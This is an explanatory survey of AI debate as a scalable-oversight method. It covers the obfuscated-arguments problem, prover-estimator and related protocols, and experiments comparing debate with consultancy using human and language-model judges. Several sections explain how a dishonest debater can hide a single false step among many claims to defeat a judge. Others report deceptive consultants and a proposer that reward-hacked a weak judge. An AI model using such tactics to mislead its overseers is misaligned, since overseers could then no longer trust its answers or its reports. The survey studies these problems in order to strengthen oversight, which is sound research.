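Nobody can copy a human debater, so a teammate who had read only the earlier part of the debate answered the questions instead. The last rule is needed because a claim with a 98% chance of being true usually is true, and each time it is, the overconfident debater looks slightly better than the honest one. Under the new scoring, the overconfident debater loses more when a claim is occasionally false than they gain from all the times it is true.

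None of these rules stopped obfuscation. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could build an obfuscated argument for the wrong answer to every physics question they studied.

### Hiding one false step among a thousand

In the simplest example, the debaters are asked whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two secret primes, has any prime factors. The honest debater runs a quick test that shows a number is composite without revealing its factors, and offers a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks some number *X* and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. At least one of those claims must be false. But to know which one to attack, the honest debater would have to factor the number, which is so hard that encryption relies on the difficulty.

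Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to cause trouble, because the honest debater could explain to the judge that factoring is much harder than checking a short proof, so the failure to find the factor means little. But the same trick works with ordinary claims. The dishonest debater looks for a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and about equally likely to be true or false if their answer is wrong. They use the subclaim to support their answer, then defend the subclaim in the same way.

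The result is exact in formal logic. Alice can defend a false claim *F* by picking an unrelated statement *A* that neither debater can settle, then claiming both "*A* is true" and "if *A* is true, then *F* is true". Exactly one of these claims is false. If *A* is false, the first claim is false, and if *A* is true, the second is false because *F* is false. She can defend each claim with two more, using new statements that nobody can settle, and exactly one of the four is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and still only one is false. If each statement she picked was independently as likely to be true as false, every claim is equally likely to be the false one.

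Bob knows that *F* is false, so he knows that Alice's argument contains an error. But he can't say where it is, only that each claim has about a one in a thousand chance of being wrong. If he challenges a claim at random, it will almost certainly be true.

Now suppose that Alice is honest and has given a sound argument with 1,024 steps. A dishonest Bob can make the same claim, that there is an error somewhere but he can't tell where. The judge again sees a long argument that one debater defends and the other disputes. Every step in the sound argument is true, but so are 1,023 of the 1,024 steps in the obfuscated one. A judge who starts at even odds and finds that one random step is true should raise the probability that the argument is sound to 50.02%. After 100 different steps have proved true, the probability is still below 53%, and it takes more than 900 to reach 90%.

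Honest arguments in the physics debates were also long, so an honest debater could not count on standing out by giving a shorter and cleaner one. Barnes and Christiano published two honest arguments that were less than half written out and already had about 30 claims each. The widest disagreement about any final claim was between roughly 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

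Experts often have good reasons for their answers that are hard to put into words. A physicist, for example, may trust an approach because it has worked on many similar problems. To convince a lay judge, the physicist has to build a different and much longer argument from simpler ideas, and may not be able to spot a mistake in it as quickly as in their own reasoning. The physicist may be right that any flaw would have shown up by now, but be unable to prove it to the judge.

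Barnes and Christiano concluded that people should trust a long argument only if it is still small enough for someone to find a single error, or robust enough that only many errors could make it wrong. They believed many important decisions cannot be justified by either kind of argument. In complexity terms, they thought debate between efficient debaters could be trusted only on problems in MA, which is essentially NP with a checker that may use random choices. That is far short of PSPACE, and close to what a judge could do with a single AI system, according to the 2018 paper.

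### Why the problem returns after 2023

In the comments on Barnes and Christiano's report, a reader suggested making both debaters write out their full arguments before the debate. The reply was that this works, and is close to how debate would probably run in practice, but only when the argument is short enough to write down. The 2023 protocols are similarly restricted to tasks whose steps Bob can recompute, so Alice can't hide an error among claims that nobody can settle.

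This protection fails when the full argument is too long to produce, a case that the 2023 paper left open. Brown-Cohen and Irving took up this case the following June in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024). They noted that an AI system's work can in principle always be broken down into steps that people could judge, since both the work and human judgement are computations, and one computation can usually simulate another with only a polynomial slowdown. But even a polynomial slowdown can make the breakdown too long to be practical. For example, a model may have learned a quick rule of thumb from its training data, and the full justification for that rule could be about as long as the data.

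They added a second oracle to the theory to represent what the debaters know but people don't. Either oracle may answer "I don't know". Suppose an AI system solves a problem in 1,000 of its own steps, and each of these unpacks into 1,000 steps that a person could judge. Under the 2023 protocols, the honest debater would have to go through all one million steps. It would be much less work for Alice to write out only her own 1,000 steps, for Bob to pick one, and for Alice to unpack it. Bob would then point to a faulty step among those, and the judge would check it. Alice and Bob would work through about 2,000 steps in total.

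This shortcut, called recursive debate, fails if each of Alice's 1,000 steps is a question that the debaters' oracle answers with "I don't know". Alice can answer them anyway and get just one wrong. Bob then has to unpack every step to find the error, which again means checking a million steps.

As a defence, Bob could set Alice a test question whose answer he secretly knows. If she claims that a number has no factors in any of a thousand intervals, he can multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice about the result. If she claims to know the answer and gets it wrong, he has shown that she can't answer such questions. This works in general only if Bob can make test questions with known answers and Alice can't tell them from the real ones.

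Bob can't do this for some problems. A cryptographic hash function turns any input into an output that looks random. Finding an input that gives a particular output is extremely hard, so Bob can't prepare a solved example. He could easily make one if he could also choose the output, because he would only have to hash an input of his own. Brown-Cohen and Irving tried restricting debate to problems for which Bob could always make test questions, but one natural restriction would have required the models to solve other problems that are believed to be intractable.

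A reader of the 2024 post pointed out a simpler difficulty, which is that the fresh copy of Alice could just answer "I don't know". For that to count against her, the judge would have to be sure that the test question was no harder than the real one. According to the reply, nobody knew how to state such an assumption in a useful way, and a different protocol would follow.

### Betting on the opponent's estimates

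Brown-Cohen and Irving announced that protocol a year later in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Bob, now called the estimator, says how likely each part of Alice's argument is to be true and no longer has to find the error. Alice, the prover, has to show that his estimates are wrong.

In the corrected version of 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues set out the game roughly as follows:

1. Alice answers a question yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. A random draw using Bob's probability gives a yes or a no, and Alice earns a small reward if it matches her answer.
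2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into a few subclaims. An agreed rule, such as a majority vote, determines whether the claim is true once the truth of the subclaims is known.
3. Bob assigns a probability to every possible combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities picks one combination, and the rule turns it into a yes or a no. If Alice said that Bob's earlier estimate was too low, she gains when the result is above it and loses when it is below. If she said "too high", it is the other way round, and "about right" earns nothing.
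5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 with Bob's probability for it.
6. Once the claims are simple enough, a person answers the last one directly, and that answer settles Alice's final bet.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The maximum reward grows at each stage by a factor of *ρ*, which measures how sensitive a claim may be to its parts. With *ρ* set to 4 and two rounds of splitting, Alice can earn at most 1/64 at the start, then 1/16, then 1/4, and finally 1 when the person answers.

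Suppose Alice defends a false claim by splitting it into ten subclaims that all have to be true. One of them is false, and neither debater knows which. In recursive debate, Bob would have to choose one to attack and would be right only one time in ten. Here he says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, which gives each subclaim a 90% probability of being true.

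Alice now has no bet that gains her anything on average. Suppose a person will judge the subclaim she picks. If she says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 the nine times out of ten that the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 the one time it is false, which averages to zero. Saying "too high" also averages to zero. She missed the starting reward too, because Bob's first estimate was 0%.

In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's announcement, a reader raised the case where Alice knows which subclaim is false. She could then choose it, say that 90% was too high, and win 0.9. Irving replied that the theory assumes both debaters have the same knowledge and skills, as two copies of one model would. If Alice is a stronger model, he expects that she could make arguments that Bob cannot defend against.

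An honest Alice can win if Bob lies. Suppose her claim is true and Bob says it is almost certainly false. He can keep giving low estimates until the person contradicts him at the end, or he can switch to the truth earlier and contradict his own previous estimates. Either way, Alice collects a reward. Because the rewards grow, this one is larger than what she lost through his earlier lies.

### The theorem and its price

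Theorem 6.1 applies to questions for which there is a proof of the right answer, whether yes or no, that a person with enough time could check. Write *V* for Alice's total reward, *d* for the number of times the debaters split a claim, and *q* for the number of subclaims in each split. The theorem has two parts:

- **Completeness.** If Alice can correctly answer every question her argument raises, and the argument is stable, she has a strategy that earns her E[*V*] ≥ 1/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹ whatever Bob does. If each condition may fail for a share *γ* of questions, this still holds for all but at most 2*γ* of them.
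- **Soundness.** Whatever strategy Alice uses, there is a reply for Bob that keeps her average reward to E[*V*] ≤ P[Alice is right]/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹ + *η*, where *η* is a margin that can be made as small as desired by giving Bob more computation.

Alice therefore earns more on average by being right. In a second theorem, Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that if training comes close enough to the best possible play, with Alice committing to a strategy and Bob replying to it, she answers less than a fraction 5*ε* of questions incorrectly. A smaller *ε* requires training closer to the ideal and allows fewer exceptions to the conditions.

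Bob's computation, as a multiple of Alice's, grows in proportion to *q* × 2³ᵠ × *n* × *d*²/*η*², where *n* is the length of the question. This multiple is modest only if each claim is split into very few subclaims, since 2³ᵠ is 512 with three subclaims and about a billion with ten. Deeper debates also require more computation from Bob, because the margin *η* must be small compared with 1/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹ or it would hide the difference between right and wrong answers. The claim that Bob needs about as much computation as Alice is correct in the sense complexity theorists use, but it is little help in estimating how much computation an actual model would need.

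The proof constructs Bob's strategy by starting with estimates that treat every combination of answers as equally likely. Whenever Alice can tell the estimates from the truth, the proof adjusts them, and after a limited number of adjustments she no longer can. But each adjustment uses the correct answers, which nobody has, so the procedure cannot be run, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out. The proof shows that a good and reasonably small Bob exists, but ordinary training would have to find him.

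The soundness guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so a single debate's score is imperfect evidence about a single answer. The protocol relies on human judgment at the end of the debate, and a reader of the 2025 announcement asked what happens if people share a bias, such as judging unpleasant claims to be improbable. Alice could then steer the debate to a claim they misjudge, where Bob would lose either for contradicting them or for contradicting himself. Irving agreed that systematic bias was a big issue but thought protocols might be able to resist some kinds of it.

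### Arguments that are too fragile

The completeness half of the theorem needs stability, meaning that small errors in Bob's estimates for the parts must not add up to a large error about the whole. Suppose instead that a true claim depends on ten subclaims all being true, and each of those depends on ten more. Bob can say that the claim is false, give each subclaim a probability of 90%, and give each of the hundred smaller parts 99%. His estimates are consistent at every stage, because a hundred small doubts are together enough to make the whole claim probably false.

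When a person confirms one of the parts, Bob is off by only one percentage point and Alice gains 0.01. With *ρ* set to 4, the theorem would have guaranteed her 1/64, or about 0.016. Each further round of splitting divides her gain by ten, while the guarantee would shrink only by a factor of four. Bob would honestly give the same numbers if one of the hundred parts were false and nobody knew which. The protocol cannot distinguish the two cases any better than the judges of 2020 could, so Alice's sound argument fares almost as badly as the obfuscated one.

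Brown-Cohen and colleagues say this failure errs on the side of safety, because an unstable argument may be correct and still lose, but the protocol does not reward Alice for a false one. They hope she will learn to choose more stable arguments. For instance, a model that writes software could supply many tests, so that its case holds even if Bob doubts any one of them. Mathematical proofs are harder to repair because one bad step can ruin the result. The researchers suggest requiring debaters to write mathematical subclaims in Lean, where a computer can check them, and keeping debate for less formal evidence.

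How fragile an argument is depends on how it combines its parts and how close the result is. Li and colleagues, from two universities and Google DeepMind, found that stability is the same thing as a quantity that complexity theorists already used, called fractional block sensitivity. The table shows it for three arguments based on 99 published papers, together with the rough number of random challenges needed to catch a lie after three rounds of splitting:

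| Alice's argument | Sensitivity *ρ* | Challenges after three rounds, about *ρ*³ |
|---|---|---|
| Most papers support the claim, and 66 of the 99 do | About 4 | 64 |
| Most papers support the claim, and 50 of the 99 do | 50 | 125,000 |
| All 99 papers must support the claim, and they do | 99 | 970,299 |

The last figure is the total number of claims at the bottom of the argument, so in that case debate saves no work compared with checking them all.

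Li and colleagues use this quantity in a simpler protocol, published in October 2026. Alice splits her claim into parts and says which are true. Bob calculates how sensitive her argument is to errors. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit *ρ*, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks a part at random, with more weight on the parts that matter most, and they repeat the process on that part until they reach one a person can judge. If Alice's answer is wrong, Bob has at least a 1/*ρ* chance of picking another false claim in each round, which is about one in four for the first argument in the table.

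Bob only has to know how the argument fits together, not whether any part is true. Unlike in prover-estimator debate, he has one strategy that works against every Alice on every individual question. But the debaters have to repeat the debate on the order of *ρ*ᵈ times to be confident of catching a lie, which is practical only when *ρ* and *d* are both small.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it uses human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. Even a checker who sees the whole argument and has an honest Bob to help needs on the order of *ρ*ᵈ answers, counting Bob's own predictions of what people would say. The 2023 method can get by with asking a real person only one question, but the debaters still have to predict the other answers. So for arguments in which every part must be true, obfuscation has no general solution within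 the model that all the debate theorems so far have used. A better protocol would have to use something about how people judge, or something the debaters know, that the model leaves out.

### How much it matters

Barnes was impressed by the mathematics of prover-estimator debate but did not think it should change anyone's mind much about obfuscation. In the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's announcement, she called the paper's title a bit misleading for promising to avoid obfuscation. The problem in 2020 was telling honest arguments from dishonest ones that look the same. A protocol can always avoid rewarding the dishonest ones by rejecting both kinds, and she didn't think prover-estimator debate solved her original examples. Irving said he agreed.

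She saw two remaining hopes. The first is that obfuscation may turn out to be rare, either because such arguments are hard to build for most false claims or because honest debaters can usually find a compact, stable argument for what they know. She acknowledged that the honest debaters in her experiments may have used poor tactics and might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. The second is a protocol that detects when the debaters would know where to look for a flaw. A mathematician can often tell quickly whether a proposed lemma is right, even in a long proof, whereas nobody can tell which interval contains a prime factor. The limit that Li and colleagues proved does not rule out such a protocol, because their model omits that kind of insight.

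The discussion of the 2024 post offers some support for the first hope. A reader suggested that an obfuscated argument has to spread its doubt thinly over many steps, which may often be difficult. A false translation, for example, would probably soon contradict itself. The reply was that weak forms of obfuscation are common, since anyone asked for the best available option may suspect that more work would find a better one. But in most of those cases Bob can win by doing some of that extra work. Factoring is unusual because it has no useful partial answers.

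Jan Leike, while he was leading alignment research at OpenAI, thought many people had overreacted to the problem. He saw no good reason to have ever expected debate or similar methods to keep working indefinitely as AI systems improved. He also did not expect obfuscation to be a major obstacle for some time on the tasks he cared about most, above all using AI to do alignment research. He said many people at DeepMind and Anthropic were still optimistic about versions of debate.

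Leike's view is compatible with the mathematics, which shows that fragile arguments can defeat a protocol but not how often a useful task will depend on one. His view is harder to reconcile with the 2020 experiments, in which people debating physics problems used obfuscation successfully. They didn't need superhuman ability, only a judge who understood less than they did. Research plans also often rest on several assumptions that all have to hold. Still, the 2020 debaters were deliberately looking for ways to win with false answers, and it is unclear how readily a model would learn to do the same in training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer that obfuscation is likely in some settings because it emerged naturally among people.

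Experiments could help settle this, but only if they are designed to detect obfuscation. In 2025 Irving said that the oversight experiments since 2020, with or without debate, had been too underpowered in various ways to do so. His team at the UK AI Security Institute hoped to arrange more debates with human participants and to build datasets that would expose the problem. Barnes recommended using well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and testing whether they reach the right answer with very high reliability. A study that only tests whether debate beats some baseline needs many cases, so each case gets few resources and shallow treatment, which leaves little room for a long argument with a hidden flaw.

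Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the safety case, suggested asking whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. The debaters would see the textbook's proof, but the judge would not. A dishonest debater could present a different, valid proof, so checking its steps would not reveal which proof the textbook uses, and both sides would have to argue about which approach a textbook would naturally take. People may want similar judgements from an AI researcher, and it is unclear what independent evidence for them would look like. When Li and colleagues summarised the experiments with language models in October 2026, they cited some evidence that debate helps certain weak judges, but no test of obfuscation.

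## Experiments on whether debate helps a judge

Most experiments on debate test whether a judge picks the right answer more often after a debate than without one, which is a simpler question than the one the theorems address. The debaters are either people or language models that researchers have prompted to argue but haven't trained to debate.

### The common design

The judge gets a question and two answers, one right and one wrong. Two debaters each argue for one of the answers, usually for a few rounds, and the judge then chooses. The researchers know which answer is right, so they can measure how often the judge picks it. Guessing would give 50%. They compare the judge's accuracy with that of similar judges who answer unaided or after hearing from only one expert.

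A debate can help only if the debaters know something the judge doesn't. The early experiments created this gap with QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. In the usual version, the debaters can read the story, but the judge sees only their arguments and the passages they quote. Because the stories are fiction, general knowledge is almost no help to the judge.

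The version with one expert is called consultancy. The expert argues for a single answer while the judge asks questions, and half the time the researchers assign the expert the wrong answer. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced consultancy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* as a worst case of RLHF. In RLHF, too, a person rates one system's output with nobody there to object. Consultancy represents the bad outcome of such training, an expert who tries hard to make a wrong answer sound right. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that everyday chatbot use has the same structure, because one person has to decide whether to accept one model's answer.

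The consultant argues for the right answer half the time and a wrong one the other half, which makes consultancy comparable with debate but also easy to beat. A judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%, whereas a person who always accepts a real assistant's answers is right as often as the assistant is. Beating the unaided judge is usually a harder test.

### Human debaters at New York University

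The earliest of these studies, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), found no benefit. The researchers, at New York University (NYU), hired 14 experienced writers. Each wrote a short argument for one answer to a question about a story and picked up to three passages from the story to support it. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds with the story to choose between two answers. Some workers also saw the selected passages, and some saw both the passages and the arguments. The workers did best when they saw the passages without the arguments.

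The writers had not replied to each other, so the researchers suspected that adding rebuttals would help the judges. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), ten writers added counterarguments, and 16 judges, whom the researchers had picked for doing well in a pilot, had up to five minutes for each judgment. The judges answered 72.2% of questions correctly with arguments and counterarguments, compared with 74.8% when they saw only the selected passages. The difference was not statistically significant, and it remained insignificant when the researchers gave judges a stronger incentive to abstain if unsure.

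In both studies, the judges could look through the story themselves, so they depended less on the debaters than a judge who never sees it would. The exchanges were also short and fixed in advance, so judges couldn't ask about anything they doubted.

Michael and his co-authors, also mostly at NYU, changed both of these things in 2023 and recruited better debaters. Twelve of their 19 participants were undergraduates from the university's debate team. Each participant both debated and judged, though never in the same debate. The judge could not read the story, but could ask questions and decide when to end the debate. A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 quoted from the story, and the software marked the quotations as genuine.

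Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 consultancies. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would turn up about one time in 25. The debates were also about a third shorter than the consultancies and revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, so the judges weren't relying on having the whole story quoted to them.

The judges' scores depended on how much probability they gave the right answer, with a small penalty for each extra round. On average, a judge in a human consultancy would have scored higher by saying "50%" at the start and stopping. Consultants arguing for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time.

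Michael and colleagues found that in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. They inferred that more skilful debaters would make debate more reliable and consultancy less so. This is plausible, but each percentage comes from only about 25 mistakes, and dishonest debaters would also be more skilful. The researchers added consultancy partway through the project, and the mix of participants changed over time, so the comparison between debate and consultancy wasn't perfectly controlled.

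They also tried GPT-4 as the debater and found no advantage for debate. Judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies. GPT-4 kept repeating quotations and rarely addressed its opponent's points. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%), perhaps because its false arguments were easy to spot.

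### Persuasive language models

Three months later, researchers at University College London, Anthropic and several other organisations got language models to debate much better. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used the same QuALITY stories and again hid them from the judge. Their strongest debater, GPT-4-Turbo, wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model without access to the story picked the most persuasive one. The debates lasted three rounds and had a total limit of 900 words.

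| Study | Debaters | Judges | Debate | Consultancy | Unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% | Not tested |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% | Not tested |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Language models | 76% | 54% | 48% |

The 21 human judges had all passed a training phase, and they made 953 judgments in the main test. Some could question the debaters after each round, while others only read the finished debate, and the two groups were equally accurate. This is some evidence against Irving's view in 2022 that judges need to ask questions. A dispute over what happened in a story may leave little to clarify once both sides have quoted from it.

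The experiment also tested whether debate keeps working as debaters get better at winning, which matters more for training than the accuracy of any one debater. Khan and his co-authors made 20 debaters of varying strength by combining four models with different ways of polishing their arguments. They ran a tournament and gave each debater an Elo rating, the measure of skill used in chess. They then had copies of the same model debate each other. Judges were more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings, because as debaters became more persuasive, they improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. In consultancy, however, more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate.

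Khan and colleagues suggest that the consultancy result arose because RLHF had already made the models good at arguing for correct answers and poor at arguing for false ones, so further optimisation helped most when they argued for false ones. This also limits the experiment, as they acknowledge, because all their debaters had been through training that favours honesty, and a model that had learned to deceive might behave differently.

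They also doubted that the method would work without verified quotations. If the judge can't check what is in the story, a debater with the wrong answer can invent a different story in which that answer is right.

### DeepMind's study of 2024

Debate might still have helped only by bringing hidden passages to the judge's attention. In July 2024, eleven researchers at Google DeepMind, including Brown-Cohen and Shah, published *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues), an experiment designed to go beyond this. They argued that hiding a text is an artificial handicap. A system more capable than people would also know more and be better at mathematics and logic, so the gap between debater and judge should reflect those differences too.

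They used nine sets of questions, took 128 questions from each, and reduced each question to one right and one wrong answer.

| Type of task | Question sets | What the judge lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | QuALITY; BoolQ, with shorter articles; GPQA, with an article that explains the answer | The article |
| Closed | MMLU, on many college subjects; TruthfulQA, on common falsehoods; PrOntoQA, on artificial logic puzzles; GSM8KQA, on mathematics and coding; GPQA, on very hard science, without an article | Ability, if the judge is the weaker model |
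| Multimodal | MMMU, on college-level questions with images | Nothing, because judge and debaters were the same model |

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and the consultant. It wrote four versions of each argument and picked the most persuasive. Language models also stood in for human judges: Gemma 7B (the weakest), GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro. All of these models are now several generations old. The experiment took about five million model calls.

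Debate beat consultancy on all three types of task. The comparison with a judge who answered alone was much less favourable:

| Judge | Extractive tasks: debate against no article and no help | Closed tasks: debate against no help |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

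When the debaters had an article that the judge lacked, debate helped every judge except the weakest. But even Gemma 7B did better with the article itself than with debate. In closed tasks, where nobody had an article, debate helped only GPT-3.5 by a statistically significant amount. On questions with images, debate made no significant difference compared with no help. This last result is weak evidence about oversight, because only Gemini 1.5 Pro could process images, so it was both debater and judge.

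Kenton and colleagues thought consultancy was probably a weak comparison. They said strong evidence for debate would be a judge doing clearly better with debate than unaided, or as well as a judge with the article, but they saw neither. They considered Gemma 7B too weak to learn much from a debate, while Gemini 1.5 Pro had nothing to gain from hearing copies of itself argue over closed questions. The two judges of intermediate strength are therefore the best guide, and debate helped them little or not at all when no text was hidden.

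The researchers suggested that some training in judging debates might help, but they did not test this. Developers train and test language models mainly on answering questions directly, so judging a debate may be an unfamiliar task.

### When the debater picks a side

A developer would normally train a model to argue for its own answer rather than an assigned one, so DeepMind's researchers also studied "open" versions of both methods. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for the answer it chooses. In open debate, one debater argues for the answer it chooses and its opponent argues the other side. The researchers reused existing transcripts, selecting those in which the assigned answer was the one the model would have given when asked directly.

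In open consultancy, the consultant was about equally convincing whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. In open debate, the judge was slightly less likely to accept a right choice but much more likely to reject a wrong one. The second effect matters most for training, because a judge who accepts a model's mistakes will reward the model for making them.

Overall accuracy can hide this difference. In an invented example, a judge accepts 90% of a consultant's choices, right or wrong, but in a debate accepts 85% of right choices and 50% of wrong ones. If the model chooses correctly 90% of the time, the judge is right about 82% of the time under either method. If the model chooses correctly only 60% of the time, the judge's accuracy falls to 58% with consultancy and 71% with debate. Debate is therefore most useful on questions that the stronger model often gets wrong. In the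 actual experiments, judges were more accurate with open consultancy on extractive tasks, presumably because a model with access to the article was usually right. On the other tasks, the two methods were about equal.

### Persuasion and extra rounds

DeepMind also retested whether stronger debaters make judges more accurate. It used the four models plus a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that picked the best of four arguments, and each debater made only an opening argument. Every debater was more persuasive when it argued for the right answer. On extractive tasks, stronger debaters also made judges more accurate. On closed tasks, the debaters hardly differed in persuasiveness, and the judge's accuracy hardly changed. The effect was smaller and less consistent than in Khan and colleagues' study, which suggests that their result depended partly on QuALITY.

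Choosing the best of four arguments did not make judges noticeably more accurate, and judges who read one round did as well as those who read three. The researchers called both results mildly negative signs for debate as a training method. In the theory, each round of debate narrows the dispute. Since extra rounds did not help the judges, the debaters in these experiments probably weren't doing that.

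### When a critic is worth hearing

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, published in May 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal returned to tasks where the judge sees everything the debaters see, and asked when debate helps. They used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require inferring a rule from coloured grids. One model proposed a solution and argued for it. A second copy, the critic, agreed or disagreed and explained why. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct.

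Neither the proposer nor the critic had to defend an answer they thought was wrong. This makes the comparison with consultancy fairer, since the consultant is the same proposer without a critic. It also makes the exchange less like debate in the original sense, because the critic may agree with the proposer and both can win.

The results below use macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. The solve rates are for each model working alone.

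| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Their solve rate | Judge's solve rate | Gain over consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) |
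| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the first three pairings, where debate worked, the critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the problem and the solution. In the last two, where debate failed, the critic and judge were about equally good at this. The gap in solving ability doesn't explain the pattern, because it is wider in the last row than in the first.

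The judges also behaved differently. In the successful pairings, they treated the critic's objection as a claim to check. In the other two, they checked far less once a critic had spoken, and mostly summarised what each side had said. Since both differences appeared together, the experiment can't show which mattered more. Elasky and his co-authors also stress that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, though they can support a hypothesis. They warn that their test doesn't apply straightforwardly to debates in which both sides are assigned, so it may not explain DeepMind's mixed results of 2024.

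Where debate helped, it mainly reduced the share of wrong solutions that judges approved, by 7 to 10 percentage points. Judges rejected about as many correct solutions as before. Almost all of the improvement in these tasks came from the critic's opening statement, which was an independent critique, and removing the later exchanges made no measurable difference.

### Imitating training by selection

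A 2026 study by Arcadia Alignment, a research group with a scalable oversight team, measured whether the proposer's own answers improve, which is closer to what a developer wants from training. The study still did not change the models' weights. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, and in the longer version 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model judged every combination. From these scores, the researchers calculated which solutions would win if the proposer could pick the best of *n* attempts and the critic the best of *m*. Training also makes a model produce more of what the judge rewards, so picking winners gives a rough idea of where training would lead.

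The main experiment covered only 28 problems, because the longer version cost about $500 per problem. The problems came from LiveCodeBench (programming), ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) and miniF2F (mathematical proofs in Lean). When the proposer faced the judge alone, selection improved its answers to the grid puzzles by about 20 percentage points. But on the programming problems, selection led to reward hacking, with the proposer winning more often while its answers became less accurate.

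Adding a critic reduced this problem in programming and Lean. A rebuttal round improved accuracy further on programming and puzzles but lowered it in Lean, where letting the proposer think longer before answering was more useful. On the other two tasks, debate was better than an equal amount of extra thinking.

Having the critic pick its best critique instead of using an ordinary one made no detectable difference. This is surprising because the theory behind debate relies on an opponent who attacks as well as possible. Arcadia Alignment doesn't treat the result as settled, because the estimates were noisy and the proposer may not have been under enough pressure for a stronger critic to matter.

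One of its examples shows how a critique can persuade a judge despite containing an error. A program used a made-up formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a branching network. A weak critic tried a network of three points in a line, starting from the middle, and decided that the program's answer of 6 was correct. The judge then gave the program a 59% chance of being right. A stronger critic tried the same network and said the answer should be 4, which lowered the judge's estimate to zero. The correct answer is 5, because it takes one step to reach an end and then four more on average to reach the other. The stronger critic was right that the program fails on this network, but its own calculation was also wrong, and the judge accepted it.

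### People with mistaken beliefs

The human judges in the earlier experiments had no opinions about the stories beforehand. People supervising AI will often have opinions, and some of those will be wrong. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied judges with prior opinions, using ten scientific and technological topics such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. They collected 507 human judgments across five experiments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as debater and consultant. The judges chose between two statements before and after the exchange, and the researchers aimed for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic.

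Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy made no significant difference (51.3% to 48.8%). The debate result is encouraging because the judges were people and no text was hidden, but 57.6% is not far above guessing. In another experiment, a weighted vote among several judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Weaker language models did not benefit in the same way as people. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop was not statistically significant. Both models already knew most of the answers, so they had less to learn than the people did. Carro and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't assume a method that helps people will also help a model that replaces them.

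Debate may not be the best format for a very weak judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares it with a method in which two models work through their disagreement step by step to try to reach a consensus. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the experts, the cooperative method did 6.3% better than debate for the weakest judge, but about 3% to 4% worse for the two stronger ones. Checking an agreed solution was apparently easier for weak judges than deciding between two sophisticated opponents. However, the two models may agree on something false, which is a risk that debate is meant to address.

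### From judging debates to training debaters

None of these experiments tests the 2023 protocols. If one of them used the example of the literature review of 1,024 studies, the judge would read a few hundred words from each side about whether 613 studies qualify, then decide which side seemed right. Under the 2023 protocols, a person would assess only the one study in dispute. Khan and colleagues make a similar point about the original proposal. The accuracy of judges who read the whole debate is therefore not evidence for or against the theorems.

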